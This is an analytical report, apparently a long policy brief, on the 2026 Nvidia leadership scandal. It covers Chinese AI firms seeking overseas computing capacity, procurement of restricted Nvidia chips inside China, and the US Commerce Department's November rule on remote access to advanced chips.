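Lutnick's position was also weakening. Two people familiar with the situation told Reuters that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out (*China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). A growing number of lawmakers blamed him for the administration's refusal to put dozens of Chinese companies on a trade blacklist. If the Axios account was right, the president had already agreed to a crackdown, and Lutnick, who was delaying it, might soon lose his job.

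### The draft rule on remote access

The delayed measures targeted suspected smugglers, but another plan directly threatened the lawful renting of chips. In November The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the Commerce Department was close to finishing a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The article also said the rule could help the department answer its critics.

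The draft covered seven countries: Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil, Norway and South Africa. 황 summarises its main terms:

- Exporters would need a US licence to send chips of Blackwell class or better to those countries.
- They would have to give more information about who was buying the chips and why, and the US government would supervise their use afterwards.
- Data centres run by American companies could avoid the licence requirement if they blocked remote access from China.

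The list included the main South-east Asian locations where Chinese companies rented computing power, and the department might publish the rule that same month. The report was right about the plan's direction but not all its details, since the final version named five countries and left out Norway and South Africa.

### Congress

On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that he favoured limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress" on the matter. His remarks mattered because he led the president's party in the House and had great influence over which bills reached a vote. Lawmakers were promoting at least four bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, and the bills would have affected renters in very different ways.

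| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect on overseas renting |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of controlled chips | Direct |
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers track advanced processors and report suspected diversion | Small if the chips stay where they are |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules | Could make later loosening harder |
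| Match Act | Press US allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China | None directly, but it could slow the supply of domestic chips |

Some lawmakers wanted to attach the proposals to the annual defence authorisation bill, which funds the military and is treated by Congress as essential to pass. Rozen lists three of the bills as already in the Senate's version. The other, the Remote Access Security Act, was still waiting for the Senate to act. In the short term, firms renting computing power therefore faced a greater threat from the Commerce Department than from Congress.

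Huang's resignation was unlikely to end lawmakers' interest. House Foreign Affairs Chairman Brian Mast and two other leading Republicans had already asked him for a private briefing and expected him to testify before Thanksgiving (26 November). Democrats, who were due to take control of both houses in January after the midterm elections, were investigating Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers and the administration's licensing of those sales, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

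### How far the scandal was the cause

Work on the remote-access rule began before the scandal became public. On 28 August, two months before the New York Times story, the Tom's Hardware article *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* relayed a report by The Information that the administration was considering such a rule, aimed at access through Thailand and Singapore. The Commerce Department could show the rule to trade groups as early as September, although there were doubts about the department's legal authority to impose it.

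The August report named two countries, Thailand and Singapore, and the November report named seven. The scandal may have led officials to widen the rule, but the first two countries may only have been the examples that reached the press.

In May, Trump and other officials received a highly classified memo about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, so some of the people who considered the rule in August may have known about the relationship. But in January the House had already voted to regulate remote access, and the White House's accusations against Moonshot in July gave officials a separate reason to act. They would probably have drafted some rule of this kind even without the relationship.

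The scandal better explains the timing. Trump's approvals in May and August had produced no crackdown on suspected diversion. He gave another approval a week after the New York Times story, and the remote-access rule followed on 16 November. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. That would make sense if other officials had lost patience with Lutnick's department. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" but also saw the influence of the Huang saga in it.

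The midterm elections of 3 November make it harder to isolate the scandal's effect, because the Democrats' victory also raised the odds of tighter controls. Chinese experts told Global Times that Washington had wanted such controls long before Huang resigned and was using the controversy as a pretext. The dates support the claim that Washington already wanted the controls, but they don't settle whether the scandal was a pretext, because officials who sincerely thought it had exposed a danger would also have used their existing draft.

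Even with these questions unresolved, a Chinese company that needed Blackwell chips for its next training run had reason to expect new US curbs. It had read that a rule was nearly ready, and it could see that the rule's opponents were in trouble. On 13 November, shares in Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai fell because investors also feared tighter restrictions.

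## The rush to reserve overseas capacity, 12 to 16 November

Some Chinese AI companies tried to reserve Nvidia computing power abroad because new curbs looked likely. Three people familiar with the matter described the effort to Reuters, which published the story on 12 November, hours before Nvidia announced Huang's resignation. They described internal discussions and enquiries to data-centre operators, but did not mention any signed contracts.

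### Talks, enquiries and contracts

Reuters' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to reserve Nvidia capacity overseas. Some companies had contacted data-centre operators about doing so. Two of the three sources said smaller AI laboratories were considering similar steps, including approaching the big providers of rented computing power in South-east Asia.

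The story mentions no completed deals, chip numbers or prices. A Reuters market report the next day still described companies that had tried to rent capacity, according to a summary on the news site China Money Network. "Rush" is therefore a strong word, because the sources mostly described companies that were still deciding.

The sources would not name the cloud provider, and the description fits several companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Its decision could affect many others, because cloud providers rent computing power both to train their own models and to resell to customers.

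It is also hard to tell how much of this activity was new. Chinese companies had been moving their training abroad for more than a year, so operators would have had calls from them in November anyway. The only evidence linking those calls to the scandal is a plausible account of the companies' motives from three anonymous sources.

The sources said the companies worried most that the scandal would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate. The bill still needed a Senate vote and the president's signature, and officials would then have had to write rules under it. The more immediate threat turned out to be a rule the Commerce Department was already finishing, which it announced four days after the Reuters story.

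Alibaba and Tencent may have had a more specific reason to worry. Two people told Reuters that Alice Huang had business and investment ties to both, and to other big Chinese technology companies. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent immediately responded. Singapore business filings provide firmer evidence of one link, showing that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian firm linked to Megaspeed, received money from Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Alibaba owns. The financing is not itself evidence of diversion, but it could have drawn attention to Alibaba if Washington had acted against Megaspeed's partners.

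The scandal also affected China's unofficial chip market. Two of the people said traders and intermediaries had started stockpiling restricted chips because buyers feared a wider US crackdown on smuggling. In March, US prosecutors had already charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and two others with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in South-east Asia. Prosecutors said the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion went on to China. No court had convicted the defendants.

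Blacklisted buyers could still get chips. Procurement records show that a Chinese university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October. For a buyer willing to break the rules, a chip already in China has an advantage over one rented overseas, because later rules on remote access cannot cut it off.

### The scandal came first, then the resignation

The rush began before Huang's resignation was announced, though both stories appeared on 12 November. An American radio station's website carried the Reuters story on the rush at 05:31 UTC, early afternoon in Beijing, and the Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) followed at 07:26. Nvidia notified US regulators of the resignation more than eight hours after the first copy appeared, at 13:52 UTC (8:52 a.m. in New York), according to secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang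 resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (2026). Mills's *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) appeared on Axios within ten minutes of the notification.

The summary of the regulatory filing gives 11 November as the date Huang's resignation took effect, but Nvidia's announcement of 12 November called it "effective immediately". Huang may therefore have already left the job when Reuters published its story, but the public did not know, and the story describes him as chief executive.

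Some companies may have guessed that Huang would leave, but the sources talked about what the scandal might do in Congress, not about losing an ally at Nvidia. They didn't say when the first talks or enquiries took place. These could have started any time after the New York Times story of 29 October, or only after Huang publicly admitted on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife.

### What a reservation could protect against

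A company renting chips can pay by the hour, if any are free, or reserve a fixed number for a fixed period. Reuters did not report what terms the Chinese companies discussed. In a reservation, the customer usually agrees to pay for the whole period whether or not it uses the chips, often with some of the money up front, and the operator agrees to keep the chips available at a set price even if someone else later offers more.

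For a Chinese company, the most ordinary benefit of reserving capacity was protection from competitors. If many companies tried to rent at once, the late ones would pay more or find nothing available. A reservation would be worth far more if Washington barred new contracts but let existing ones continue, as governments sometimes do to avoid disrupting a service that people have already paid for.

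A reservation did not protect a customer from a rule that also stopped existing service. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer when the law requires it. An operator in Malaysia that needed more American chips would be very unlikely to defy the US government to keep one client.

To take an invented example, suppose a company weighing these outcomes wants to rent 1,000 Blackwell chips for a year at $3 per chip per hour. The rent comes to $26.3 million (1,000 × 8,760 hours × $3). The operator asks for a quarter of that, $6.6 million, as a deposit and keeps it if a new law ends the contract before the service starts. The company estimates that going without the chips would cost it $50 million in delayed products, after subtracting the rent it would save.

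| What happens next | Result of reserving, compared with waiting |
|---|---|
| Prices and rules stay the same | No difference |
| Rents rise by half | Saves $13.1 million |
| A rule bars new contracts only | Saves $50 million |
| A rule also stops existing contracts | Loses $6.6 million |
| The company turns out not to need the chips | Loses $26.3 million |

If we ignore higher rents and changes of plan, the company should reserve even if it thinks the harsher rule is seven times as likely as the milder one, because it is risking $6.6 million to save $50 million. If the contract made it pay the full rent whatever the law said, it would be risking $26.3 million, and reserving would make sense only if the harsher rule was less than about twice as likely as the milder one.

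The clause about changes in the law could therefore matter more than the price. After a government ban, an operator that had borrowed to buy servers would want the rent to continue, and the customer would want to stop paying. Both knew by then that a rule might be close, so they had good reason to argue over this clause, which would slow any deal.

The draft rule that The Information described in November gave Chinese companies some reason to reserve overseas capacity. It controlled new shipments of Blackwell chips, which suggests that servers already installed in Johor might have remained available to Chinese customers. Reservations for servers that hadn't arrived were much less secure, because the US government could block the shipments. Data centres run by American companies were also a poor choice, because the draft gave those companies a motive to drop their Chinese customers.

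*Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the final rule restricted remote access itself, so the value of a contract signed that week depended on how the rule treated existing customers.

The rule took effect a week after the Reuters story, which is usually too soon to finish a large training run. A laboratory that lost its cluster partway through could copy home the weights it had saved, but it would need another cluster to finish the run.

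### How investors reacted

On 13 November investors in Hong Kong sold shares in the companies that had most to lose if access to American chips got worse. The Chinese AI model developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell 10% and 8.2%, according to *中国人工智能指数在英伟达CEO辞职后下跌* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent fell less, by between 3% and 4% each, probably because they have large businesses in shopping, advertising or games.

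Analysts saw the same danger. Chelsey Tam of the research firm Morningstar told Reuters that Chinese companies with language-model businesses could suffer if Washington further limited their access to American chips. Another research firm, Gavekal Dragonomics, thought tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could come as early as the end of the year, according to China Money Network. Washington acted sooner, announcing the rule on remote access the following Monday.

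Shares in Chinese chip designers rose on the same fears, since a company that can't rent Nvidia chips may have to buy domestic ones. By midday on Friday, 13 November, Cambricon was on course for a weekly gain of about 22%, its best in six months, and Hygon for a gain of 7%, but the mainland market fell that afternoon. *A股再度午后跳水，与“黄仁勋辞职”有多大关系？* (赵, 2026) reports that more than 4,700 shares ended the day lower and that ChiNext, an index of growth companies listed in Shenzhen, closed down 3.3%.

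Nearly all of Cambricon's gain came before the resignation was public. On Thursday its shares rose more than 13% at one point and closed up 8.11%, according to 金融界's *突发！寒武纪盘中股价冲上1000元！* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. On Friday morning they added only 1.2%. Thursday's 13% rise came in the morning, before the Reuters story as well, so traders were not reacting to news of a rush for overseas capacity. According to 赵, the market was trading on the expectation of Huang's exit on Thursday and reacting to the exit itself on Friday.

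Other news was pushing chip shares up too. A market commentary that 金融界 republished on Thursday morning credited the jump partly to the crisis at Nvidia and partly to news about the training of DeepSeek's V5 model. Hygon had also obtained a commitment for a loan of up to 720 million yuan (about $108 million) to buy back its shares, according to 金融界's *A股头条* (2026), and buybacks tend to support a share price. The weekly gains therefore don't show how much of investors' enthusiasm for domestic chips came from the scandal.

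Innolight and Eoptolink make optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light so that servers can exchange data over glass fibre. Both companies earn a large share of their revenue in the United States. Innolight's Hong Kong shares were down about 7% at midday on Friday, the news agency Cailian Press (财联社) reported, and its mainland shares had lost about 5% in early trading, according to 金融界. Eoptolink's shares also fell.

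According to Reuters, Washington was preparing to act on national security grounds in a way that might keep new Chinese transceivers out of the United States. Such a ban would hurt both companies even if every Chinese laboratory could still rent chips freely in Johor. 赵 reports that investors also wondered whether Nvidia's next managers would keep to Huang's plans for new products and for securing factory capacity, which worried Nvidia's suppliers worldwide. The fall in the two companies' shares is therefore weak evidence of what investors expected for Chinese access to computing power.

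### The companies that reported no disruption

On 16 November Global Times' *Several Chinese tech firms report no disruption from Nvidia CEO's exit* (2026) set a calmer picture against what it called "hype" following foreign media reports. It quoted four companies, most of which had been answering questions from investors:

- Sharetronic Data Technology, which sells AI computing services, storage equipment and smart devices, said that business was normal and that it bought equipment through established, compliant channels.
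- Zhuhai Bojay Electronics, which makes automated testing and assembly equipment, said the matter was not directly related to its core business.
- Hongfucheng, which makes materials that carry heat away from electronics or block electromagnetic interference, said that orders and deliveries were on schedule.
- Desay SV Automotive, which makes electronics for cars, said the resignation had had no impact on its operations.

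There is little reason to doubt these statements, but they don't contradict Reuters's report. The companies were telling investors whether Huang's exit had harmed their current business, while Reuters's sources were describing what AI developers and cloud companies feared Washington would do next. A car electronics maker could have a normal week while a Beijing laboratory was calling operators in Johor to look for capacity.

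Sharetronic's answer is the most relevant because it is the only one of the four that sells AI computing services. It also said it would keep developing options based on domestic computing technology to respond to supply chain changes. Any company would benefit from having such options, but the remark hardly suggests that Sharetronic expected its supply of American chips to stay secure. Hongfucheng was also cautious, noting that a change in a customer's strategy could still affect its orders.

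According to the Global Times article, domestic computing firms had reported no significant fluctuation in Nvidia chip prices. This seems at odds with Reuters's account of stockpiling by traders, which ought to push prices up. The article did not name the firms or specify the chips. Both accounts could be right if the stockpiling had only just begun, or if the firms meant chips they had bought through official channels.

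## The $3.2 billion of projects inside China built around restricted chips

Developers in China were also counting on Nvidia chips that the company could not freely sell them. On 13 November, the day after Huang resigned, Reuters reported finding computing projects worth more than 23 billion yuan that relied on the H100, H200 or H800. Some of the buyers were universities and ventures with local government backing, so demand for these chips went well beyond the big internet companies. It is much less clear how many of the chips arrived.

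### What Reuters counted

According to *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (Baptista, 2026), Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures, then added up the reported values of the projects and equipment agreements it identified. These documents are better sources than the anonymous accounts of the rush for overseas capacity because other people can find and check them.

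The $3.2 billion total is hard to interpret because it combines money that developers hoped to spend, had committed in contracts or had already spent on finished sites, and Baptista gives no breakdown. It also covers buildings, power systems and other infrastructure, so only part of it would go to Nvidia chips. But Reuters could have missed a lot of buying, because a private company that buys servers from an intermediary usually has no duty to publish a notice.

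The $3.2 billion figure is slightly too low. Converting 23 billion yuan to $3.2 billion requires a rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, but the rate that week was closer to 6.75, judging by a conversion in Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). At that rate the projects come to $3.4 billion. The Singapore-dollar figures in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), a copy of the Reuters story, imply the same amount. Reuters's "more than $3 billion" is its own total, rounded. The $200 million difference matters less than how much of the money anyone will actually spend.

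### Two county data centres

Baptista singles out a converted commercial site in Gansu, a poor province in north-western China. The site's developer expected to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year. Reuters could not establish whether the chips had arrived.

Radio Free Asia's Mandarin service, in *西工大购芯片公告消失 两百亿项目生变* (2026), found a project that matches the description in cost and size, the Yunjing computing centre in Jingtai county. A local company planned to turn a commercial building there, once part of a business incubator, into a data centre. The tender of 22 June was for about 3,072 "Nvidia H100(200)" cards in 384 servers. The developer wanted the equipment in place before November and the building work finished by 13 December.

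On 20 July a consortium of a construction company and an engineering institute won the contract for 1.156 billion yuan (about $171 million). A provincial newspaper reported in August that work had begun. Radio Free Asia found no public record that the chips had arrived, that anyone had inspected the equipment or that work had stopped.

The budget is another reason to doubt that the project could get H200s. The contract comes to about 376,000 yuan per chip, which presumably has to cover the building work too. In late October, a server with eight H200s sold for more than 6 million yuan, so 384 of them would cost at least 2.3 billion yuan, twice the value of the contract. The same money would have bought many more servers a year earlier, and it might still have been enough for H100s. Unless the contractor had already secured its servers, the project was in trouble before Huang resigned.

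A plan in Xianyou, a county in Fujian province, was at a much earlier stage. A listing by the county's Investment Service Center describes a 4.5 billion yuan data centre in which every computing server would use H100 chips. The first phase would provide 4,600 petaflops, or 4.6 million trillion operations per second. That is the output of about 4,650 H100s if the county was counting 16-bit operations. In the second phase, Huawei's engineers would help local industries find uses for the computing power, although Huawei makes rival chips.

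The county gave 4.5 billion yuan as both the project's total cost and the investment it expected to attract, so it was looking for outside investors to pay for all of it. Tighter US controls might deter those investors, but the project has no chips to lose because it hasn't yet raised the money to buy them.

Plans like these were common by 2026. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that towns and counties all over China were competing for data centres and sometimes winning them from major cities. It also describes worries about overbuilding, so some of the projects might fail for lack of customers even if they got all the chips they needed.

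The 23 billion yuan would pay for roughly 61,000 chips and the buildings around them at Jingtai's cost per chip, or roughly 24,000 at Xianyou's. Two projects are a very small sample, but even the higher estimate is only about 6% of the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies were renting abroad. The projects in the Reuters review therefore probably mattered far less to China's total computing power than overseas renting did.

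An earlier count was higher. In 2025, Bloomberg reviewed investment plans in which Chinese companies hoped to deploy about 115,000 H100 and H200 chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. That number is also for chips the companies wanted to install, which can be very different from the number they received.

### How Nvidia could have both 0% and 34% of the market

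Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's market share in China had fallen from 95% to zero. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still accounted for 34% of AI accelerator shipments in China in the first half of 2026. Both figures can be roughly right, because Huang was describing Nvidia's own ability to sell data-centre chips there, while IDC was estimating how many accelerators reached the market.

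Huang's account fits the near-zero revenue from Chinese data centres that Nvidia reported in August. But Chinese customers could still get Nvidia products in ways that barely affect that revenue.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had been buying workstation cards, the RTX Pro 6000D and RTX Pro 5000, for simpler AI work, according to China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026). An analyst counting the chips that companies use for AI could reasonably include these cards, though they are not the data-centre products Huang meant. Distributors could also deliver chips that Nvidia had sold months before. If Nvidia sells a server to a company in Singapore and someone later smuggles it into Shanghai, a Chinese user gets the chips without Nvidia making a sale in China.

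Baptista does not report how much each of these contributed to IDC's 34%. Licensed H200s can't explain that share, because the first deliveries came only in August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). A share of shipments is also a poor measure of computing power if a workstation card counts as much as an H200.

Nvidia had probably lost most of its direct business in China while many Chinese customers kept using its products. Baptista points out that neither percentage shows how the restricted chips in the Reuters review reached their users.

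### How restricted chips reached Chinese buyers

Restricted chips in Chinese data centres were not necessarily smuggled. Operators may have bought H800s before exporting them to China required a licence, and some companies had licences for the H200 by 2026. H100s are harder to explain, because US officials would normally have refused a licence for them until January 2026.

Reuters did not link any of the projects in its review to Megaspeed or to the allegations about Huang. The review and the scandal appeared in the same story because tighter enforcement could affect both.

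Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips at a different site, a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a single rack holding 72 of Nvidia's most powerful chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The Shanghai case makes large-scale diversion easier to believe, but it is no evidence of where a developer in Gansu meant to get its servers.

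In September, C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, corporate data and South-east Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips "likely" reach Chinese users (C4ADS, 2026). One is direct buying by universities and research institutes, which is the easiest route to document because these institutions publish their purchases. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists examples from July 2025 to January 2026 in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing.

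Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, the university with military ties that bought H200s in October, does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It has been on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, since 2001, and US policy since 2019 has been to refuse most licences to export controlled technology to it. Its management school nevertheless bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $130,000) from the little-known company Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne.

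Radio Free Asia collected several other notices, including one from the same university that the news agency AFP had reported.

| Buyer | Hardware | Price in yuan | Date of notice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | 2 H200s | 874,700 | 21 October |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | 2 H200s | 796,000 | 4 September |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s | 769,800 | 8 September |
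| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s and 2 RTX 5090s | 426,000 | 18 June |
| Shandong Computing Center, Jinan | RTX 5090 cards and DGX Spark computers, one batch | 148,500 | 17 June |

These purchases are tiny next to a data centre with thousands of chips. Two H200s can run a medium-sized model or adapt one to a new task, but are too few to train a leading model. The records are still useful because they show that a blacklisted university found two H200s from suppliers inside China twice in seven weeks.

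Northwestern Polytechnical also rented computing power. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, worth about 441,000 yuan each, for servers with eight H200s. The servers were for fine-tuning models and training them by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. In April another of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan to use at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

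The university does not seem to have paid extra for being on the blacklist. If each of the January contracts covered one server running around the clock, the rent was about 10.8 yuan ($1.60) per chip per hour. In July the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences accepted offers of H800s at 10 yuan an hour, according to Radio Free Asia. The two prices look similar, given that the H200 is the better chip.

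Rentals like these are difficult for Washington to stop. The January 2026 policy's safeguards on remote use cover only chips exported under it, not servers that entered China by another route. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation told Reuters that Washington should look at who ultimately uses the computing power and for what purpose, not only at who buys the chips. That would be the right test for Northwestern Polytechnical, but US officials have little means of applying it when a Chinese university rents from a Chinese provider.

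The Jinan purchase is weaker evidence than the buyer's name suggests, because the centre may have bought only products that Nvidia markets in China. The Shandong Computing Center, also called the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, has been on the Entity List since 2021. In June it gave a Tianjin company a contract worth about $22,000 for RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. The standard RTX 5090 needs a US licence for China, but Nvidia also makes versions for the Chinese market, and the notice did not specify which version the centre was buying. Nvidia advertises the DGX Spark on its Chinese website.

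The sale is a problem because of the buyer. A product that an ordinary Chinese customer can lawfully buy may still need a licence if it goes to an organisation on the Entity List. The notice therefore shows that Nvidia products reached a blacklisted supercomputing centre, but not that the centre obtained the kind of accelerator that large models need.

Such evidence may soon be harder to find. Both of Northwestern Polytechnical's notices had disappeared from its websites by mid-November, and Radio Free Asia had to read the October one in an internet archive. An unnamed source told the broadcaster that future notices about Nvidia chips might circulate only internally. If that happens, a later review of public documents could show fewer purchases even though buying had continued.

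### What was at risk

Reuters described the projects in its headline as imperilled by Huang's exit and by US scrutiny. Baptista lists the dangers as delays, interrupted supplies and costly redesigns. But Washington had restricted all three chips long before the scandal. The scandal could still disrupt the supply of licensed H200s and of chips from the unofficial market, so it threatened projects still waiting for chips much more than finished ones.

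A finished site can keep running whatever Washington decides, because US officials can't switch off its servers. But it will still need replacement chips, since some accelerators fail over years of heavy use at high temperatures. An owner that can't order replacements from Nvidia has to keep spares, buy chips from traders at the going price or take them from other servers. Otherwise, the site gradually loses capacity.

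A developer with a half-finished building and no chips is in the worst position. It has already spent money on construction, and may owe interest on it, but has nothing to rent out. It can wait for Nvidia chips, buy them on the unofficial market at whatever price sellers ask, or change the design to use domestic chips.

Software is usually the most awkward part of such a change. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which provides ready-made routines for the arithmetic that models need. A common model may run on a Huawei chip after modest changes, because the popular programming tools support both companies' chips. But engineers have to rewrite any routine hand-tuned for Nvidia's chips, then check that the new version is accurate and fast enough. Both China Money Network and Li (2026), in *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI*, cite CUDA as a reason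 Chinese customers still want Nvidia's products.

Customers of a data centre that rents out its chips would have to do much of this work themselves, and they might prefer to rent Nvidia chips elsewhere. The developer could therefore finish its redesign on time and still struggle to find enough customers.

The conversion is possible, though. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that a growing number of Chinese laboratories were trying to move the earlier phases of training onto domestic chips by June 2026, and presents five models trained on them. These laboratories have skilled engineers who can adapt their own software, but conversion would be harder for a county data centre with dozens of small customers.

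Moving to domestic chips also requires changes to the network. An H100 server connects its eight chips with Nvidia's own links, and many large clusters also use Nvidia switches to connect the servers. Domestic chips use different links, so the developer may have to replace switches and cables it has already bought. A developer that stays with Nvidia can also have trouble getting fast networking equipment, because US controls cover it too. C4ADS's list of purchases includes an Nvidia Quantum-2 switch for a medical AI project at Peking University.

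Switching to Chinese chips would also take more electricity. Huawei's Ascend 910C does roughly three-quarters as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, so the Jingtai site would need about 4,000 of them to match 3,072 H100s. Even if each used no more power than an H100, the site's demand would rise from about 4.3 megawatts to 5.7. The developer would need a bigger grid connection, more cooling and more floor space, or have to accept less computing power. It would also have to find the chips when domestic ones were scarce.

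Some developers may have to redesign their projects regardless of what Washington does. In November 2025, The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) reported that Chinese regulators had ordered state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on projects further along case by case. Constantin's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Beijing was also drafting a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres with 80% homegrown technology.

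The Jingtai tender specified Nvidia cards by name seven months after the reported order. The project may have had no state money, or local officials may have ignored the order, with or without permission. But Chinese regulators could still bar any state-funded project in the Reuters review from using the chips, even if it got them past US controls.

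## The US rule on remote access, 16 to 19 November

On 16 November 2026, four days after Reuters reported the rush for overseas capacity, the US government extended its export controls to cover computing power rented by Chinese companies. From 19 November, a supplier needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knew the site would provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. Data centres that already did this had until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

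The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is 132 pages long. Its main restriction applies to data centres anywhere abroad and depends on where their customers have their headquarters, so a data centre in Japan can need a licence to serve a client based in Hangzhou. Some early accounts misstated this scope. For example, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as restricting data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Iran.

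The text also uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the rule are the same Nvidia chips as before.

### From a free service to a controlled use

BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and it confirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Operators in Johor who rented to Chinese laboratories could therefore cite a written policy. Wiley Rein thinks the November rule narrows that policy considerably but does not overturn it completely.

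The new rule keeps some of the old policy because it regulates the supply of chips. It is an end-use control, so a supplier may need a licence depending on what the buyer will do with the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in the Senate, would also let BIS regulate remote use directly.

The new control is in section 744.24 of the export regulations. It applies to anyone who exports a covered chip from the United States, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. This will usually be Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor. The Chinese customer doesn't apply for the licence and may not know whether the company it rents computing power from has one.

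According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the fullest of the law firms' analyses, the new control covers the restricted data-centre chips, servers containing them, and related software and technology, but not memory chips sold separately. Foreign-made goods are normally exempt from US controls if American parts make up a small enough share of their value. The new control has no such exemption, so an operator can't avoid it by buying servers assembled in Taiwan.

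A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will serve Chinese customers on a large scale. Under the export regulations, a supplier has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that this will happen or deliberately avoids finding out. A distributor that sold 2,000 Blackwell chips to a new company in Johor whose only known client was a Beijing laboratory could hardly defend itself by saying that it never asked who would use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects suppliers and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

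The control applies to customers whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. ByteDance therefore can't avoid the control by leasing through a Singapore subsidiary. It can't rent through an intermediary either, because the control also covers indirect access.

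A start-up that moved its real headquarters from Beijing to Singapore would be a harder case. If no Chinese parent company remained, the start-up might fall outside the headquarters test even with the same founders, engineers and customers. An operator would have to judge whether the move was real and would face the penalty for getting it wrong.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The control applies when a data centre provides these customers with more than 12,000,000 of aggregate total processing performance. The regulations calculate the TPP of a single chip as follows:

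**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so doubling MacTOPS gives the speed on an ordinary specification sheet. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. The regulations exclude the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for data containing many zeros.

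The H100's TPP is about 15,830. The result is the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, because the chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers but their bit length is half as great.

The aggregate is the sum of the individual chips' figures, the method used in BIS's instructions for licence applications, which CustomsMobile reproduces. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,830, the figure for one H100, gives 758 H100s. The other figures below come from Nvidia's specifications in the same way.

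| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold | Equivalent hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,830 | 758 | About 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | About 42 eight-chip servers |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | A little over four 72-chip racks |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | Just under three 72-chip racks |

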